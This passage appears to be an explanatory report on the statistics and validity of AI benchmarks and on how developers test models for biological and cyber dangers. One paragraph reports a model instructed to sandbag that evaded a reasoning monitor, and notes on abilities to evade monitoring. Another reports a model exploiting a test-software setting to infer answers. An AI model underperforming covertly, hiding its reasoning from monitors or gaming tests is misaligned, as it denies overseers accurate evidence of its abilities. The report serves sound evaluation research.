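The margin of error also assumes that the problems are a random sample, which is never true of an expert-written test. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems in the areas they knew, and no formula can show how a model would do in areas where nobody agreed to write problems.

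Scores also vary because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the items. With one attempt per item, two-thirds of the variance in its score comes from luck on those attempts and one-third from the choice of items. Running such a model many times on Tier 4 would reduce the margin from 15 points to about 9, and reducing it further would require more problems.

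Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true margins 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as published.

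### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A solves 31 of the 41 problems and model B solves 24, a gap of 17 percentage points. If the models had taken separate tests of that length, the margin of error on the gap would be 20 points, and the result would be weak evidence that A is better.

But both models took the same test, so their results can be compared problem by problem. Suppose both solved 23 of the problems, both missed 9, A alone solved 8, and B alone solved 1. The 32 problems where they had the same result don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 9 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would occur only about 4% of the time.

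Miller gives the standard error of the gap in such a paired comparison as:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results, which is positive when they tend to get the same items wrong. In this example r is about 0.56, and the margin falls from 20 points to between 13 and 14. The extra precision doesn't require more test items, but it does require results for every item, and many developers publish only totals.

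Even with pairing, a very small test can reliably detect only large gaps between models. Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 independent items to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time. With his assumptions about noise, the smallest gap that 41 items can reliably detect is 29 points if each model tries each item once, and 17 points if it tries each item ten times. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on Tier 4, a lead of roughly five problems. Even if it solved everything that GPT-5.5 solved and five more, chance could explain the lead, because two equally good models that differ on five problems would split them 5–0 about 6% of the time.

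A leaderboard makes many such comparisons at once (15 pairs for just six models), so some gaps will look significant by chance, as on ForecastBench. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their order held up only after both pairing and correcting for the number of comparisons.

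Related items reduce precision here, as they do in forecasting tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large, so DROP is only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. In an expert test, one author may write several related problems on a favourite subject. If Tier 4's problems came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would give about the same precision as 26 independent problems, and the margin of error for a score of 50% would grow from 15 percentage points to 19.

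### Item response theory

A plain percentage gives every item the same weight. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each item a difficulty (b) and a discrimination (a), and gives each model an ability (θ). The usual curve that links them is:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. The table shows three invented items and two possible levels of ability.

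| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance at ability 1 | Chance at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| R | 2 | 3 | 5% | 95% |

One model gets items P and Q right but misses R, while another gets P and R right but misses Q. Both score two out of three, but they probably differ in ability. The first pattern has a probability of 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.95, or about 19%, at ability 1 and about 3% at ability 3. The second has a probability of about 3% at ability 1 and about 24% at ability 3. R counts for more than Q because it separates the two ability levels much better.

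The method also explains why very hard tests have a short useful life. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a fixed number of questions can either measure a narrow range of ability precisely, if they are similarly difficult, or cover a wide range with a lot of noise, if their difficulty is spread out. Tier 4 has only exceptionally hard problems, so it could barely distinguish between models in mid-2025, when they solved almost none, or in late 2026, when the best solved nearly all.

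Estimating an item's difficulty and discrimination requires many test-takers, and expert tests seldom have enough. In Stanford AIMS Lab's grid of HLE results, only 39% of the cells are filled, which leaves about seven right-or-wrong answers per item, too few to estimate both values reliably. The gaps also distort the averages, since two systems with different cells filled were scored on different items.

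### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies a similar method to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying formula, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope and each model a capability. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its staff are co-authors.

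Two tests can be compared through a model that has taken both. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 1, the curve would make FrontierMath 2.7 units harder than the competition. It would then predict a competition score of about 94% for a second model that took only FrontierMath and scored 50%. The real calculation fits all the scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

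The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and scaled the other models' scores to match. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. When the index launched, a 5-point rise corresponded to about a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

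The index is much better at showing this trend than at ranking the leaders. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, but their 90% intervals all ran from about 159 to at least 164. Epoch AI's later page *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a best score of 173, above the central trend line for every date in 2026.

Claims that progress has accelerated also need some caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found almost the same change in their own data. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The statistics alone therefore don't establish that progress sped up, though the switch to reasoning models is an independent reason to believe it did.

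Wrong answer keys make models' abilities look closer together than they are. On the first version of FrontierMath, a perfect model could score only about 58% because of them. Suppose one model can solve 70% of the sound problems and another 95%. If all the keys were correct, a curve with a slope of 1 would put the models 2.1 units apart, but with the wrong keys they score 41% and 55%, which the same curve puts only 0.6 units apart. The full calculation reduces this effect because it can adjust FrontierMath's slope and also draws on other tests.

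Missing scores are another problem. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI, but four can still leave the estimate very uncertain. Qwen3-Max has an estimated ECI of 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The missing results are also unlikely to be random, since developers tend to report the tests on which their models do well. Epoch counters this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

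A single number also hides specialised skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on one with images, and Epoch warns that a model built for one field may get a low ECI even if it is excellent there. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection, that a point on such a scale need not always represent the same amount of capability. The gains from 130 to 140 and from 150 to 160 look equal on the chart but may differ greatly in what they let a model do.

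### The same model under two harnesses

A harness is the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes a test, and it can affect a score more than all the sampling error described above. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% under the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% under its Provider Adapter harness.

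The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage context, the record of the session that the model can draw on as it works. ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness as the like-for-like figure. It measured Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in July, so Astra's lead was about 33 points. Using Astra's 99.9% from the other harness would more than double that lead, but it would compare the two models under different conditions.

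The higher score still shows what a customer might get from the model with OpenAI's own software around it, but the lower one is better for comparing models. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is true only of the higher score.

Scores on expert tests also depend on how the test is run. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath harness, a model that has used 660,000 tokens (short pieces of text) has to submit an answer in its next message. The answer must be a small program that finishes within 30 seconds, so a correct but slower method scores zero. Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under different conditions because developers had no programming access to it. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, staff entered the problems by hand in an app that gave the model web search. Its scores of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4 were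 records at the time, but nobody knows how much web search contributed.

Scores should also be reported alongside cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its main index but that Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

### Which humans, and under what conditions?

"Above expert level" can describe very different results, depending on which experts took the test and how. It matters, for example, whether each expert answered only questions in their own speciality. On a hypothetical biology test that covers four specialities equally, experts get 80% right in their own speciality and 30% in each of the other three. The human baseline is 42.5% if everyone answers every question, but 80% if experts answer only within their speciality. A model that scores 60% is above the first baseline and well below the second.

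A model can be compared with one specialist who takes the whole test alone, or with a team that passes each question to the right person. Both comparisons are valid, but a laboratory with a difficult problem would usually use a team, so the single-specialist baseline makes a model look more useful than it is.

The number of people who take the test matters as much as the number of items. RadLE's figure of 83% comes from four radiologists. If they had scored 75%, 80%, 85% and 92%, which average 83%, the margin of error on a typical radiologist's score would be about 12 points, even before allowing for the small number of cases.

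Time limits can make a test measure speed instead of skill. An afternoon's attempt at a FrontierMath problem would be weak evidence of whether a specialist could solve it. A fair human baseline for Tier 4, with one 16-hour attempt at each of the 41 private problems, would cost about $66,000 at $100 an hour. Its margin of error would be as wide as that of a model's score.

Experts also need tools comparable to the model's and a reason to try. If the model has Python and a library of papers but the expert has only pen and paper, the expert's score will understate what they can do in ordinary work. An expert on a flat fee may give up on a hard question after ten minutes, whereas the software makes the model continue until it answers or reaches a limit. A bonus for correct answers would reduce this difference. Unless the experts' tools and pay are reported, readers can't tell whether a model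 scored higher because it is more capable or because the experts worked under worse conditions.

### Does the score measure what the name says?

A precise score is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks. About 78% of these papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

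These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an average kappa of only 0.52. The review also ends in 2024, so it misses HLE and other later tests.

Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This is sensible for the competition, but it means a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

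In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the tests measure the abilities they are named after. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same supposed ability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked the reasoning tests more closely than other tests of bias.

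The range of model sizes is a less damaging explanation for some of this correlation. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest are better at nearly everything. Height and vocabulary would also be strongly correlated in a group of children aged 4 to 16, although they are different things. Comparing only the best models might separate the abilities better. The study also left out tests that need human graders, so it provides little evidence about the rubric-based tests of professional work.

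### Do specialised scores predict real work?

The best evidence for a link is indirect. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicted METR's measure of task length well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). METR's tasks resemble a day's work more than exam questions do, but they are still tests. Epoch also asked two mathematicians to try Deep Think on problems of their own, and both found it a useful assistant, which is roughly in line with its record score on FrontierMath.

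But the mathematicians also noticed failings that FrontierMath can't detect. In six of the eight cases that Paata Ivanisvili tried, the model cited work that did not exist or did not contain the result it claimed. FrontierMath marks only the final answer, so false citations cost nothing. Epoch also gave Deep Think an olympiad problem about a snail that has to cross a grid of hidden monsters. The model gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten attempts, each time with completely wrong reasoning. A test that marked only the answer would have scored it 40%. (The problem was already public, so the model may simply have remembered the answer.)

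FrontierMath rates each problem in Tiers 1–3 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it requires. Deep Think did worse on problems that demanded more precision (a correlation of −0.24) or more background (−0.22), while creativity made little difference (−0.09). Epoch concluded that the model had mainly become better at recalling relevant mathematics and calculating accurately. None of the three ratings explains more than about 6% of the variation, so these correlations are only weak evidence of what the test measures.

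A model can score very differently on different tests of work. Epoch lists Gemini 3 Pro at 40% on GDPval but 1% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. In late 2025, then, nobody could have predicted a model's value to a freelancer's client from its GDPval score. The best model has since reached 41% on the Remote Labor Index, so the low score did not mean that such work would stay out of reach for long.

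A very low score can also mislead. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on tax work that requires searching a client's records for problems the client missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting 95% of the rubric. If a rubric has 20 equal criteria and a model has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it will meet the 19 needed to pass only 7% of the time. With an 85% chance per criterion, it will pass 18% of the time. A pass rate of 10.8% may therefore come from a model that gets more than four-fifths of the work right. Whether such a model is useful depends on how quickly an accountant can find the remaining errors, compared with doing the work from scratch. Surge sells training data, so it benefits from showing that models still have a lot to learn.

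A more direct check would rank several models on a specialised test, then rank them again on real jobs in the same field, judged by clients who don't know which model did the work. Three models would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of three agree perfectly one time in six. With five models, this happens one time in 120. If grading each model's work cost the $200,000 estimated for GDPval, grading the work of five would cost about $1 million.

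## What can these tests show about dangerous capabilities?

AI developers also use expert-written tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They can't ethically let people try to build a weapon, so they test the model on skills that building one would require.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Suppose a harmful laboratory project requires someone to plan it, obtain materials, carry out the steps and work out why experiments fail. If neither a novice nor the model can work out why experiments fail, the project will probably stall. A low score on a troubleshooting test can therefore rule out the model helping a novice with that step. The score is little evidence of whether the model could help a trained virologist, who can already troubleshoot but might want help with the planning.

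A low score suggests that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test draws out the model's full ability. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, the prompts are poor, or it lacks tools that a real user would have.

A high score takes away this reassurance, but it doesn't show that anyone could complete the project. The user may still lack materials, manual skill, or the ability to tell good advice from bad.

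Once a test is saturated, meaning that every new model passes it, developers can no longer use it to rule out danger. A pass doesn't distinguish a model that gives slightly useful advice from one that could guide a novice through the whole project, so developers need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

### WMDP: knowledge close to the dangerous kind

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants first worked out how a model might assist an attack, then wrote questions about knowledge related to the dangerous material but safe to publish. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The project cost more than $200,000, or about $48 per question.

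Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to turn its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. They also say that some of the biology questions mainly test knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. A high score on those questions shows little advantage over a search engine.

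The public set leaves out 122 biology questions that were judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after training to make them "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones, but it covers only two models from 2024, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points.

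A model can also score low because it has been trained to unlearn the material. After this training, one model's score on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on the general test MMLU fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. A developer that trains a model this way needs separate evidence that the knowledge is gone and not just hidden. Li and colleagues tried to recover it from the model's internal activity, but their results were only slightly better than random.

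### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is about practical laboratory problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and others. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the organisers removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

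For the human baseline, experts answered only questions in the areas they had named as their specialities, and they still averaged just 22.1%.

The scoring explains part of that low figure. In the version that OpenAI uses, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. If a question has six statements and an expert has an independent 78% chance of judging each one correctly, the expert will get the whole question right about 22% of the time. A model with a 91% chance on each statement will do so about 57% of the time. A 13-point difference in accuracy on individual statements therefore becomes a 35-point difference in scores.

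| Model | Date | VCT score | Experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | All |

The last two rows come from tests that SecureBio ran before the models' release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model also beat every human expert on three other biology tests.

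SecureBio interprets these results as a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. Each answer key reflects the consensus of a few virologists, and a model trained on the whole field's writing may reproduce that consensus better than any one specialist can. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If some of the keys are wrong, the test understates what models can do, which is a particular concern when people treat a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

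SecureBio says that the VCT does not directly measure danger. It covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and it leaves out material its makers considered too hazardous. A sceptic could add that anyone able to ask such detailed questions already knows a lot of virology. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to need expert help. That is plausible, but the VCT can't test it, because experts wrote all the questions.

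The VCT quickly influenced policy. *AISN 52*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the test, reports that xAI added safeguards to its models because of the results. The test's makers had recommended keeping the most hazardous virology skills out of public models while giving vetted researchers access.

### How OpenAI turns scores into a risk level

OpenAI's safety policy has two levels of biological capability that require extra safeguards. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

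OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the High level. OpenAI sets most of the thresholds at roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
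| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

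The thresholds are less exact than they look. The 80th-percentile threshold for TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of the best two or three. Astra also did worse than the experts on errors in published procedures but better on errors in unpublished ones, even though published procedures should be easier to learn from training data. The two tests used different groups of experts, which may explain this. A score just above one of these thresholds doesn't mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

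For the Critical level, OpenAI now uses four tests in which a model predicts the results of real experiments on proteins and viruses. Three of them use unpublished data, as the protein contest CASP does. Astra missed all four thresholds, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one test. These tests can still help rule out danger because models fail them. But OpenAI says the thresholds for the three new tests were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

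A low score can be misleading, as a test that OpenAI is retiring shows. The model had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Astra scored 0.0%. If credit depended on picking exactly the right protein, choosing one at random would have scored about 20%. Astra's result may therefore reflect its approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that earlier versions of the model had sometimes used the name of a setting in the test software to work out that there was only one right answer.

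### Was the model tested at full strength?

Refusals are the most obvious problem, and testers handle them differently. OpenAI counts them as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its adjusted scores. Judging by its scores on the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and declined 16. Leaving out those 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the 80% threshold.

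Leaving refusals out of the score works less well when a model refuses most of a test. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio notes that Claude Opus 4 had a higher adjusted score on a test about dangerous human pathogens but refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been the easier ones. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes began with a refusal and then gave part of the solution, so a refusal doesn't always mean the user gets no help.

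One way to avoid the problem is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for the Critical tests, and SecureBio had access to such versions of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on 400 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor detected nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens any argument that a low score proves a lack of ability, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperformed in the biology tests, because here it was following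 instructions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested some of the skills that sandbagging would require, and OpenAI's report includes the results. Astra obeyed restrictions on what its written reasoning could contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. AISI concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but it did not test whether the model does so. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, so its results are a useful check on only one part of the safety case.

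### Anthropic: from "can't rule it out" to comparing models

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covered knowledge questions, long virology tasks, LAB-Bench, expert probing and trials with people. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, even though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

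MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that by 2026 Anthropic already treated several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

Models have little room left to improve on some of Anthropic's older tests. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for several models on the long virology tasks. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, a little above the other models in the comparison.

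Anthropic also judges new models against earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 makes a similar argument. This saves a lot of testing, since a model that can do nothing new should add little risk. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and the comparison depends on how sound the original assessment of the older model was.

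### What expert judgement and written trials add

Experts can explore questions that a fixed test, such as a multiple-choice one, leaves out. Three SecureBio scientists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5. They found that it usually withheld practical details but could still help an experienced researcher identify bottlenecks and choose a direction. In one case, it proposed experiments that closely matched an unpublished follow-up study. But three people's impressions are hard for others to reproduce.

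SecureBio's experts also thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both harmful and beneficial uses, but that a person still had to make up for its poor judgement. This describes the risk more usefully than a score of 54%, although their assessment depends on who was asking the questions.

Uplift trials directly measure a model's effect on people by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's move in this direction, from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands harmful capabilities.

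Most such trials have involved only written work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. The survey listed no such trial for the other six developers it covered.

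In a later Anthropic trial with Mythos Preview, participants completed a written virology task. According to *RSP Evaluations*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the version of the model that could act as an agent. But participants with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If one critical error is enough to ruin the work, most of these plans would have failed despite their better scores.

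### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether test scores translate into practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 had access to the internet alone.

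Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than 2.5. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the model group would have put it ahead.

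Success on individual tasks was more common. For example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI models makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with AI models, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%.

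The interval is wide partly because few people succeeded at the harder tasks. It also reflects differences between tasks, because the estimate is for a typical task that wasn't in the trial, and the trial included only five. The models helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA, for which they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and a new task might resemble either one.

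### Do the tests overstate the danger?

One interpretation is that test scores overstate how much a model can help a novice in the lab. The trial's models included o3, which had already outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). If that score meant that a novice with o3 had an expert adviser, the novices with access to the models should have had a clear advantage. They did not, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Sterile technique is probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

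Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Most VCT questions include an image, but forty per cent of the model group never uploaded one. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The other interpretation is that the trial was too small and its models are now too old. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, which would take about 100,000 hours of participants' time.

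OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have improved a lot since the trial, and users have more experience with them. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the work was easier in some ways than it would be in a real project. The laboratory was already fully equipped, participants didn't have to obtain any materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks.

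The trial is strong evidence that a model can beat nearly all experts on the VCT without making novices several times more likely to succeed in the laboratory. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The best VCT scores have risen by more than ten points since o3, but they can't provide the missing evidence because nobody knows how much a ten-point rise helps a novice in the laboratory.

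The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that might prefer a reassuring result. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, which limited how much anyone could steer the conclusion.

### Cyber security: success that a machine can check

In cyber security, testers can ask a model to carry out an attack in an isolated system and have a program check whether it worked. No expert has to judge whether an answer sounds right. The model also carries out the attack itself, so the result doesn't depend on a novice understanding its instructions. A high score is therefore much closer to direct evidence of a dangerous capability.

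Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in browser software. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score, because on one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. While working on those, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. It couldn't have recalled these from its training data, and its working attacks show that the flaws are real.

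Outside testers reported similar results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack on it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber security, its first model at that level, but only High in biology.

OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests because they were saturated, and it found the public grading program for another inadequate. Isolated test systems also have no defenders who might notice an attack. But these problems are easier to fix than those in biology, because testers can use newly discovered software vulnerabilities and repeat each attack.

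### Secret questions and few reviewers

In most fields, publishing a test's questions mainly risks contamination. In biology, the questions and answers might also help someone do harm. WMDP therefore excludes any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers advised on US export controls. As a result, the published test leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, which is what people most want to know about.

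Private tests can cover more of that knowledge, but outsiders then depend on what developers report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent reports with the *STREAM* reporting standard and found that all of them did poorly at providing example questions and explaining how testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Without either, readers can't judge whether a low score is reassuring.

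Even basic facts about a private test can be unclear to outsiders. SecureBio and OpenAI describe the VCT as having 322 questions, 101 of them text-only. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions, which would leave 107 text-only. The makers may have revised the test, in which case scores from different reports are not strictly comparable.

Reviewers are even harder to find than in other narrow fields, because the organisers must also be able to trust them with hazardous material. As a result, the same few organisations do much of the work. SecureBio helped write the VCT, developed several similar tests, and assesses new models for OpenAI. It says it keeps control of its own methods, and it has published the principles it follows as an independent evaluator. But if its experts are wrong about which skills matter most, the same mistake will affect several tests.

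Outside virologists could audit the answers confidentially. Checking all 322 VCT questions would cost about $129,000, based on the earlier estimate of $400 per question for two independent solutions. That is a small sum for an AI developer. Finding suitable people would be harder, because 68 virologists have already contributed questions and many of those left may never have used the methods involved.
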